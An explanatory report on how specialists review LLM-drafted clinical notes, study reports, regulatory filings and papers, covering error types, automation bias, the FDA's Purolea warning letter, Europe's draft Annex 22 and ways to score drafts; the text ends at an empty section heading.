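# Human Review of AI-Drafted Clinical, Regulatory and Scientific Documents

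## What AI drafts and what specialists check

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce new text from instructions and source material. Hospitals, drug companies and researchers now use them to write first drafts of technical documents, including notes from medical visits, clinical trial reports and the applications that companies file before testing a new drug in people. Such text is an AI draft until a qualified person approves it. Regulators, journals and most companies still expect a specialist to check the draft and take responsibility for it. A specialist is anyone with the training to judge the content, such as a physician, toxicologist, statistician or regulatory writer.

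Parallel review is an umbrella term for this arrangement, in which specialists keep working alongside the AI and judge the content themselves. The term has no settled official definition. US agencies also use it for an unrelated programme in which the Food and Drug Administration and the Medicare agency assess a new medical device at the same time.

### The documents

A clinical note records one meeting between a patient and a clinician: what the patient reported, what the examination showed, the diagnosis and the plan. Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to the conversation through a phone or tablet and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. LLMs also draft replies to patients' messages. For example, a patient might ask through the hospital's website whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, and the nurse who opens the message sees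 a suggested answer.

A clinical study report (CSR) is the full account of a trial's conduct and results that a company gives to regulators. It can run to hundreds of pages, and its core is a set of tables, listings and figures. For example, statisticians compute how many patients in each group had a heart attack, and medical writers then describe the result in prose. The international guideline ICH E3 has set the report's structure since 1995, which makes the CSR a natural candidate for automation. The consultancy McKinsey, which built a CSR tool with the drug company Merck, reports that the tool drafts 14 required sections in five minutes.

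Before a company first tests a new drug in people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), which includes summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. For one IND that the drug company Takeda filed in 2021, the summaries had to condense 61 study reports totalling about 18,870 pages. These figures come from *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Takeda and the software firm Weave.

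Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making medicines, requires factories to have written procedures for tasks such as cleaning a mixing tank, specifying the detergent, temperature and duration. When an operator departs from a procedure, the quality team writes a deviation report on what happened and whether the batch is still fit for use. There is little public evidence on the use of AI to draft these documents. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*, a white paper, the vendor Qualio guesses that the practice is "probably already happening".

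In a systematic review, reviewers gather all the studies relevant to a question, using a method they set in advance. They search databases, exclude studies that don't fit, extract the results and weigh them. Narrative reviews follow a looser method but can still require a lot of screening. For their narrative review of AI scribes, *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) kept 57 of the 3,036 studies their search returned. For another 2026 narrative review, *Natural Products in Hashimoto's Thyroiditis*, ChatGPT helped refine search strings, sort the literature and condense text, while human reviewers decided which studies were eligible.

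In *Domain-Level Distribution of Pathogenic BRCA1/2 Somatic Mutations*, a 2026 paper on breast cancer, the researchers disclose that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and edited text from the study design, data and results they supplied, and helped with the analysis code. They checked the output and took full responsibility for it.

### How a drafting system works

Suppose a company wants to use AI to draft the CSR passage on patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. ICON's *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026) describes how a contract research company, which runs trials and writes reports for drug makers, produces such text. The steps are loading the sources, retrieving passages, applying a template and instructions, and generating text. Errors can enter at any step. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors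 in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system with similar components and sorted its failures by the step that caused them. Their system answered questions about finance, law and medicine, so their cases show how errors arise but not how often they occur in CSRs.

*Loading the sources.* The company supplies the trial protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the tables. Software extracts the text and, in systems like Leung and colleagues', cuts it into short passages. If a table is outdated, sentences drafted from it will be too, even if every other step works. Cutting can also separate text from context it needs. Leung and colleagues' system failed to explain why the Philippines has so many typhoons because the passage with the answer referred to it only as "the country", and the search did not connect that passage with the question.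 In the CSR, a cut might separate a table from the footnote that defines which patients it counts.

*Retrieving passages.* For each section, the software searches for passages that resemble the request and gives the best matches to the LLM. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A passage that ranks too low never reaches the LLM. When Leung and colleagues' system was asked which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence, it named the one with four years. The passage that gave the other defendant's sentence as eight years had fallen below the cut-off. Weave's IND tool instead sorted the extracted content by section of the application, so a misfiled study report could be left out of the summary it belonged in.

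*Applying a template and instructions.* ICON keeps templates for each client and a library of prompts, the written instructions given to the model. At Weave and Takeda, a regulatory writer and an engineer adjusted the prompts using five study reports from each application before the test began. A gap in the instructions can recur in every document. Eser and colleagues found that the drafts always left out the dose-formulation analysis, the laboratory check that animals received the intended dose. They did not trace the cause, but such a consistent omission looks more like a missing instruction than chance.

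The LLM generates text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. It can misread a passage or miscopy a number. For example, one of Weave's drafts put the onset of an effect at 11 hours when the study had 7. It can also produce a fabrication, meaning content with no basis in any source. When Leung and colleagues asked for the medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy, the answer included Parkinson's disease. Because the process is probabilistic, a second run may give different wording, as *regulatory matters*, a column in the European Medical Writers Association's journal, warns. Checking one draft therefore doesn't verify the next, even if the sources are the same. Some products combine generated prose with text produced by fixed rules, which is easier to reproduce.

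Ambient scribes work from sound, so they must transcribe speech before drafting a note. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test in which a speech-recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The software must also work out who is speaking. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, points out that a note can record a doctor's question as the patient's statement, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. Information that nobody says aloud never reaches the scribe. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* that 14 of the 17 Toronto family doctors they spoke to described scribes leaving out implicit information, such as what a patient had pointed to.

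Early mistakes carry into later steps. If the LLM works from the wrong table, it may describe that table accurately, and a reviewer who compares the sentence with the table will find no error. Source traceability, the ability to see which passage or table each statement came from, makes this comparison faster but does not show whether the table was the right one.

### How people checked these documents before

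Regulatory documents went through four layers of review, according to *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (Viswanathan, 2026): the author's own check, independent quality control, senior scientific review and final approval. Authors compared their text with the sources as they wrote. A quality-control reviewer who had not written the document then compared its numbers and cross-references with the tables, and a senior scientist checked whether the conclusions followed from the data. Approval ended in sign-off, the recorded act by which a named person approves a document and takes responsibility for it. A document either passed or failed, and Viswanathan, who heads engineering at a company that sells AI writing tools, complains that this left the industry with no measure of how good a passing document was.

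The tables had a stricter control, independent programming, in which a second programmer works from the same trial data without copying the first programmer's code. Any difference between the two results exposes a mistake. But Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, note that checking one table against another still depends heavily on visual review, and that reviewers can miss errors of arithmetic or logic.

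Clinical notes rarely had such a chain. The clinician wrote or dictated the note and signed it. Journal papers went to outside peer reviewers, who judged the manuscript but seldom saw the raw data. In all these cases, the writer was the first to check the text and knew the material.

### What changes when nobody wrote the text

Writing a clinical study report takes weeks, and in that time the writer learns which endpoints mattered, where the protocol was ambiguous and why a certain number looks odd. *The Verification Bottleneck*, an article from the American Medical Writers Association, reports that Joshua Kim made this point to medical writers at a 2026 conference. When AI drafts the report, no one starts the review with that knowledge. The reviewer has to rebuild it from the sources or do without it. The usual quality-control step compares text with tables and isn't designed to provide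 that knowledge.

Similarly, five of the 17 Toronto doctors in Huang and colleagues' study reported weaker recall of their patients when they used an AI scribe, though 12 said that scribes lightened their mental load. A clinician in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said that writing the note sometimes still brought "a new insight about what might be going on". Both findings come from small interview studies.

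ICON argues the opposite for trial reports. Its writers used to spend much of their time pulling figures out of tables and assembling text, and a ready draft lets them start on interpretation sooner. Both accounts could be true of different people, because a writer may know the trial better after spending the saved hours on its data but will know it worse after spending them on the next report. Neither ICON nor Kim offers a measurement, such as a test of what reviewers know about a trial after working with and without an AI draft.

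Reviewers also get less help from the wording of an AI draft. Human writers hedge when they are unsure, and experienced reviewers have learned to look harder where they see a "may" or an "appears to". Kim complains that LLMs do not hedge in the same way, so a wrong sentence can sound as confident as a right one. The style is not a reliable sign of who wrote the text either. In *The detectability paradox*, nine physicians and medical residents tried to tell LLM reports from human ones and were right 60% of the time. Weave's drafts were easier to recognise because they repeated stock phrases such as "The study aimed to evaluate". But a reviewer who recognises a machine's style learns only that errors are possible, and still has to find them.

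### Forms of review and the ways reviewers fail

The common arrangement is draft-first review, in which the specialist reads and corrects the AI draft. In a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, one group of doctors edited LLM drafts of discharge summaries and referral letters for simulated patients, and another group wrote the same documents from scratch.

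Independent review is stricter. The specialist works from the sources before seeing the AI's output, and someone then compares the two results. For example, a toxicologist would read the study report and write down the doses, the affected organs and the main conclusion before opening the draft. Independent programming follows the same principle, as did the screening in O'Kane and colleagues' review, where two people judged the studies separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

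*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes the same distinction for engineers who list the hazards of machines such as care robots. In "serial dependency", the engineers see the AI's list before they begin. In "independent analysis and synthesis", the AI and each engineer work without seeing one another's output, and a lead analyst reconciles the lists. The final list is their union, S_AI ∪ S_human, so it keeps any hazard that either side finds. Documents are harder to combine because two summaries of one toxicity study cannot simply be added together, and someone has to check the study report where they disagree.

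Reviewers have weaknesses that psychologists studied in cockpits and control rooms long before LLMs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly. A toxicologist shows automation bias if they see liver damage at the middle dose in the table but accept a draft that says it occurred only at the high dose. Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it usually seems reliable. A toxicologist who never opens the table because the last forty drafts were right is complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* sets three more exact conditions for complacency: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and a failure results. The same paper cites research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable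 systems, so better drafts may not make review easier.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, as often happens in a clinic or in a regulatory department near a deadline.

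An omission is required or important content that is missing from a draft. It is hard to catch because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. The psychological literature uses the similar term "omission error" differently. In the definition of automation bias that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, it means a person's failure to notice a problem that the machine did not flag. In this report, if a draft lacks a toxicity result and the toxicologist fails to notice, the missing result is the omission, and the toxicologist has missed an error.

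One reason to keep specialists, despite these weaknesses, is that a small mistake can have serious consequences. Viswanathan gives the example of a draft that says a product stayed stable for 24 months when the study ran for 23. The error is one character, but companies rely on such data to set a medicine's shelf life. A careful clerk could catch that error, but others look wrong only to someone who knows the field. For example, some of Weave's drafts gave a "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which a study finds no harm, for experiments on cells in a dish. A toxicologist knows that the term does not apply to such experiments. Someone must also answer for the document. A regulator who doubts a dose, or a patient whom it has harmed, needs a person who can explain the decision and bear the consequences, and software can do neither in law or in practice.

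## Settling who answers for the document

### The Purolea case

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent on 2 April 2026, describes the agency's October 2025 inspection of Purolea, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The owner told inspectors that the firm used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help it follow FDA rules. The agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. The inspectors found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a good product. The owner replied that the AI agent had never told the firm that the law required validation.

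The FDA cited Purolea for violating an existing manufacturing regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c), which dates from 1978. It requires a drug maker's quality unit, the staff with authority to accept or reject products and procedures, to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The agency did not object to AI as an aid in writing documents, but a company that uses it must check that the documents are accurate and comply with GMP, which Purolea had failed to do.

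Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If the firm resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also asked Purolea to promise to notify the agency before restarting, and held the firm responsible for fixing every deficiency. The agency said only that Purolea "should" hire a qualified consultant, who "should" audit the whole operation. The review is therefore compulsory, but hiring an expert who could judge whether Purolea's staff are capable of it is only recommended.

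The case does not show whether review works, because Purolea had not properly reviewed the documents. Its quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone read the batch records, which show how workers made each batch, before the drugs left the plant. The firm sold products without testing them for harmful microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and marketed unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. A plant in this state might have had poor procedures no matter who or what wrote them. The FDA also did not publish the AI-drafted documents or list their errors, so outsiders cannot judge how many errors a competent reviewer would have caught.

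*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who thinks the FDA objected to the lack of review rather than to AI drafting. She added that nobody at Purolea seemed to know enough about GMP to recognise when the AI was wrong. The missing validation supports this reading, because a reviewer who had never heard of process validation would have had no reason to look for it. Telling Purolea to review the AI's documents would have changed little unless the firm had also found someone who knew the rules.

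### The FDA's draft guidance and the older duties

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a framework for AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework does not cover most drafting. It would apply, for example, to a company that uses a model to predict how the level of a drug in the blood changes with the dose. The company would define the question and the model's role in answering it, then assess the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. It would then plan how to show that the model can be trusted for that purpose, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

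The FDA's guidance excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", provided the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Suppose an LLM summarises a toxicity study for an IND and lists the high dose as the first to cause liver damage, when the table shows damage at the middle dose. The study is as reliable as before, but the FDA's reviewers might now accept too high a starting dose for the first human volunteers. If the condition concerns only the task, the guidance does not apply, because the task is still drafting. But if the condition covers the possible effects of a bad draft, few scientific sections of an application would be excluded. The FDA does not settle which reading is right and invites companies that are unsure to ask early.

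Hogan Lovells' *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data*, a law firm's briefing, argues that drafting often falls outside the guidance. Its examples are modest, though, and include cover letters, background sections, completeness checks, and executive summaries of clinical study reports (CSRs) that people prepared by traditional methods. They do not include CSRs that an LLM drafts from the tables, or toxicology summaries like those in Takeda's test. The firm concedes that a drafting assistant can be hard to separate from a tool that plays a central part in analysing the data. Summaries illustrate the difficulty, because whoever condenses 300 pages to three has to decide which findings matter.

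People are still responsible for documents that fall outside the guidance, because older duties apply. The company behind a trial, or its representative, signs the IND on a form with a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime. A signer who honestly overlooks an LLM's mistake has not committed this crime, but the company still has to correct the application and may face delays or a halted trial.

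Another set of rules, 21 CFR Part 11, governs electronic records and signatures. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review, approval or responsibility. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign. "Authorship" would be misleading when an AI drafted the text. "Review" is more accurate, but a reader can't tell from it whether the signer compared every number with its table or skimmed the conclusions.

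Part 11 can also require a company to validate the software that produces its records. Hogan Lovells consider this close to impossible for a general commercial LLM, since the vendor keeps changing it and the same request can yield different text. They suggest that companies keep the LLM separate from the validated system that holds the official records, and move text into that system only after a specialist has verified and approved it. The assurance then depends on the specialist's review. The FDA will still hold the company accountable if it hires a vendor to run the tool.

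No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026. FDA listings mark it as a draft and "not for implementation", and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, an overview from the agency's drug centre, also calls it a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that in July the drug centre added a related document, on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, to its plans for the year, though it does not have to follow those plans. Staff changes add to the uncertainty. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, the FDA has lost its commissioner, Marty Makary, a strong advocate of AI, along with its chief AI officer and acting chief information officer.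 The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators proposed keeping LLMs out of critical manufacturing work in *Annex 22*, a six-page draft supplement to the European Union's GMP guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the Union. The annex would also affect manufacturers outside Europe, since those that export to the Union have to meet its GMP rules.

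The draft covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. LLMs usually fail the second condition, so the draft excludes them by name and adds that companies should not use them in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may use LLMs in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

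The draft does not sort documents into these two classes. Minutes of a staff meeting are surely non-critical. A cleaning procedure is harder to place, because a wrong temperature could leave traces of one medicine in the next. The draft contains rules for critical models whose output only informs a person's decision, which suggests that having a person decide at the end does not make a use non-critical. This weakens the argument a company might make that the AI's impact is only indirect because the quality unit approves the procedure before anyone follows it.

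Those rules, in clauses 3.3 and 10.5, apply when a manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model because a person makes the decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should include that person's responsibility, and the manufacturer should monitor the person's training and consistency as it would in any manual process. Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the model, someone may have to review or test every output according to a written procedure.

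A manufacturer that uses a model to look for cracked vials could test the model on thousands of vials, or test it less and have an inspector look at each vial as well. If it chooses the inspector, the manufacturer has to show that the inspector finds cracks reliably, at the end of a shift as well as at the start. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, calls this a trade and considers the human side harder. In Bhandari's experience, most teams have had far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

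Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, goes further and argues that the two clauses already establish how to control LLMs: a company needs more assurance about the person when it has less assurance about the model. The principle is sensible, but the text does not fully support it. The clauses apply to the fixed, repeatable models that the draft covers. For LLMs in non-critical work, the draft says only that companies "may" consider its principles where they apply. It also sets no minimum standard for the reviewer's performance, although it expects a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

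Drapeau explains more persuasively why LLMs fit the draft so badly. A manufacturer must show that its test data played no part in training the model, but it cannot inspect the enormous body of text a vendor used to train an LLM. It must also detect unauthorised changes to the model, which the vendor may alter without telling anyone. The draft relies on confidence scores to identify doubtful outputs, but an LLM can assign a high probability to a fluent but false statement. These difficulties would remain even if an LLM's output were perfectly repeatable.

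Many companies objected to the exclusion. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* describes wide support in the consultation for judging each use by its risk instead of banning a technology by name. The EMA has since reopened the question in *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts how the annex could accommodate LLMs and how reliably technical guardrails can prevent or catch fabricated data. It also asked what human oversight companies would still need with guardrails in place, whether that oversight would be sufficient, and whether some critical decisions could not be made safe by any combination of guardrails and oversight.

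The exclusion remains the published position. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a draft on 4 November 2026, and the EMA's inspectors planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of that year. A company that writes its procedures with an LLM today cannot know whether the final annex will forbid the practice, allow it with guardrails or treat it as non-critical.

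### Product information and journal papers

The EMA has been more permissive about documents that companies submit for approval. Its 2024 *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* allows companies to use AI, under close human supervision, to draft, edit, translate or review product information, including the prescribing summary for doctors and the leaflet in the box. Because LLMs can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, companies also need a quality review to ensure that everything the model wrote is factually and linguistically correct before they submit it.

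Translations are demanding to review. Product information has to appear in all the official languages of the European Union, so a company needs reviewers who know both the medicine and the language. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A leaflet that said "once a day" would still read well, so a reviewer who knew only the language could miss the error. The EMA's standard is that all the text must be correct, which no reviewer can guarantee, so in effect the company carries the risk of whatever its reviewers miss.

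Journals face a problem that drug regulators don't, because papers have authors and an LLM can look like one. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author in 2022 and 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ruled this out. The committee requires an author to meet four conditions: contributing substantially to the research, drafting the paper or revising it critically, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for the work. An LLM can now do much of the work in the first two, but it fails the last because it cannot take responsibility for the paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

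The human authors are therefore responsible for everything in the paper, including what the LLM wrote. They have to disclose how they used the LLM, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped with data or analysis. The breast cancer researchers who used Claude did the same.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a paper has many authors. The committee expects authors to be accountable for their own parts and to know which colleague is responsible for each of the others. This works when the statistician writes the statistical section. If an LLM writes it, the statistician may assume that the lead author checked the text, while the lead author assumes that the statistician did. Authors can avoid this by agreeing beforehand who will check each passage, but the committee's rules do not require them to record that agreement.

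### What a signature secures

All these arrangements rely on a named person or company to answer for the text. This gives regulators and patients someone to turn to, and it gives the signer, who will bear the consequences of a mistake, a reason to read carefully.

But having someone to hold responsible doesn't mean that the document was properly checked. The FDA knew whom to hold responsible at Purolea, and it still had to ask what the firm would do about products already on sale. The motive to read carefully also has limits, because automation bias affects even experts. A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer spent two hours comparing numbers with tables or only ten seconds on the document.

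*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises the more serious objection that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because the blame they take protects the system and its designers. In one of her cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the operators took much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve was shut when it had stuck open.

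Something similar can happen to a person who approves documents. Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations by risk and proposed content for the corrective action. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client had to compare several months of results to see that one site's deviations always came out as medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. Because the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it scored the events too low, including some that should have been high-risk.

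Bhandari gives no figures, and a very alert reviewer might have questioned an individual case. But the approvers saw one classification at a time, and nobody had told them that the tool had never been trained on data like theirs. If a patient had come to harm, the approvers would have been the obvious people to blame, even though the error was caused by someone else's decision to use the tool at a site it did not fit. The client seems to have recognised this, since it responded by requiring a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

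In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as risk scores used in decisions about bail or benefits. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to adopt. He thinks an institution should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it.

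Green's policies concern decisions about people, but documents are easier to check. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a toxicologist can open the study report and see at which dose the liver damage began. Reviewers could therefore find many of the errors in a draft by checking it against its sources. This weakens the claim that oversight is impossible, but only for reviewers who have the sources and enough time to use them. A doctor who has to sign twenty notes between appointments may not have time to replay the recordings, and in some clinics may not have the recordings at all.

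The best reply to both critics is to make responsibility depend on those conditions. American drug law already does so in part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, under the same Act that the FDA cited against Purolea. The president had not personally caused the problem, but was liable because the position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it. The Court accepted that an executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence. By that reasoning, responsibility for a bad review system belongs mainly with those who can change it. Manufacturing rules also require staff to have suitable education, training and experience, and companies to employ enough qualified people, which makes an impossible workload the company's failing.

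Drapeau proposes a test for reviewers of AI drafts, modeled on one that makers of sterile drugs already run. In the drug makers' test, operators fill containers with nutrient broth instead of medicine, and the run fails if microbes grow, whether the fault lay in the room or in someone's technique. A company would likewise test the reviewer and the software together, checking whether, under realistic time pressure, the reviewer can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about what caused a deviation, or an altered fact. Passing would qualify that person for one task on one version of one system, and a material change to any of these would require a reassessment.

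This is much better than a certificate of attendance at an AI course, but it is expensive if vendors update their models every few months, and Drapeau reports no results from anyone who has tried it. He admits that reviewers may have to catch failures they cannot see. The test can measure how well they find known kinds of error, but Bhandari's approvers would probably have passed a test of single classifications. Someone who can see all the results and has the authority to stop using the tool has to look for patterns.

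Drapeau also insists that a person and a model cannot share a signature. That is right, but the signer does not necessarily deserve all the blame for an error. Suppose a company tests its reviewers with planted errors, finds that they catch 80%, and decides that this is good enough. It has then accepted that about one such error in five will get through. When one does, the reviewer who signed may have worked as well as the company expected, and the company should have to defend its decision to accept 80%.

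## Measuring the errors in a draft

The number and seriousness of the errors in a draft determine whether catching 80% of them is good enough. Reviewers who catch 80% will miss about four errors in a draft that starts with 20, and four misspellings matter much less than four wrong doses.

### Scoring a draft statement by statement

The most informative way to score a draft is to split it into single statements and compare each with its source. Suppose an LLM summarises a study in which rats took a drug for 28 days at 10, 30 or 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, and writes, "Liver damage occurred only at 100 mg/kg and healed within two weeks." The statement about dose is wrong, because the study report also shows liver damage at 30 mg/kg. The statement about healing has no basis in the source, because the laboratory did not observe any rats after the last dose.

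Drafts can have five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example from the rat study | How a scorer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The draft reports liver damage only at 100 mg/kg, but the table also shows it at 30 mg/kg | Compare the statement with its source |
| Fabrication | The draft says the damage healed, but nobody looked | Search for a source and find none |
| Omission | The draft does not mention that two rats died | List the important findings in the source and look for each in the draft |
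| Wrong emphasis | The draft gives a page to how the laboratory mixed the doses and a clause to the liver | Read the whole draft and ask what a reader would remember |
| Unsupported interpretation | The draft concludes that the damage is unlikely in humans, which the study did not investigate | Ask whether the data justify the conclusion |

Wrong facts, fabrications and unsupported interpretations appear in the draft, so a scorer can find them by reading it. To find an omission, the scorer has to start from the source and decide what belonged in the draft. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would carry into the summary. An LLM then checked whether the AI's summary covered the most likely ones. Two doctors reviewed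 the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 5.6 of the ten were real omissions according to at least one doctor. That average would be lower if both doctors had to agree, but it also leaves out any omissions beyond those ten.

Scoring a draft by its similarity to a specialist's document, instead of checking it against the source, can be misleading. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries for 200 admissions into 33,522 facts and had an LLM look for each fact in the earlier notes, which are all that a drafting tool would have seen. The LLM found support for only 18.8% of the facts, so a tool that reproduced every fact available to it would still miss about four-fifths of the doctor's summary. The unsupported facts may have come from the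 doctors' own reasoning, from conversations or from decisions on the day of discharge.

The true share may be higher than 18.8%, because the LLM searched one stretch of notes at a time and could have missed facts that a doctor pieced together from several. But the comparison with the notes also showed that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B left out 4,210 of the 6,301 facts that were in the notes and that doctors had thought worth including.

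The last step is to grade each error by the harm it could cause. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate errors in AI-drafted visit notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected the note). Mistaking an electrocardiogram for an echocardiogram rated a 2. An instruction the doctor had not planned, to start aspirin for ankle pain, rated a 4.

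Doctors may agree more easily on how severe an error is than on what type it is, even though severity sounds more subjective. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026), three doctors scored AI notes item by item against transcripts of simulated ward rounds. When they first sorted the items into correct, partly correct, omitted or added, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The kappa for severity was 0.91.

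### Why one overall score is not enough

Taylor and colleagues combined doctors' ratings of each note into a score out of 4. The doctors checked for omissions, hallucinations (fabrications), bias, and "accidental inclusions", meaning real information from the visit that the AI misattributed or should have left out. Each of the four categories contributes 1 − 0.2 × severity, so a clean note scores 4. A note with one hallucination of severity 5 loses a full point and scores 3. A note with an omission, a hallucination and an accidental inclusion, all of severity 2, loses 0.4 for each and scores 2.8. The formula thus ranks a note that could do serious and imminent harm above a note with three fairly mild faults.

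The median score of the 356 notes was a perfect 4.0, yet 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error of severity 4 or 5. A hospital that looked only at the median would miss these errors. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with these errors scored 3 or more.

An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinations. If a note had 30 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, the chance that it contained at least one would be 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or 36%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.47% rate even if closer to 36% of a doctor's notes contained a hallucination.

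An automatic score can improve while the drafts become more dangerous. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on the genetics of a patient's tumour, and most patients cannot follow its reports. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs turn these reports into letters in plain German at Essen University Hospital. Each model worked first from instructions alone, then with an added sample of an expert's writing for each passage. The samples made all eight models' letters more similar to an expert's letters. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best performer, the median score for shared words rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

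Seven oncologists then examined 50 of that model's letters, two for each of 25 cases. They did not count accurate explanations as fabrications, because a plain-language letter has to explain things that the technical report leaves unexplained. They found at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, in five of the 25 letters written from instructions alone and in ten of the 25 written with samples. The model had copied content from the sample in six letters. Some of these recommended the sample patient's drug to someone for whom it was not indicated, and others cited the sample's clinical trials instead of the evidence for the actual patient.

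The doubling was not statistically significant and, with only 25 cases, could be chance. But the copied drugs are dangerous regardless of the totals, and the automatic scores did not detect them. Those scores roughly measure how much a draft sounds like an expert's letter, so copying from one can raise them. Poor language was the most common fault in letters drafted from instructions alone, at 37% of errors, while wrong facts were the most common in letters drafted with samples, at 48%. Across both methods, the oncologists found errors in only 16% of paragraphs.

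### The Weave and Takeda study

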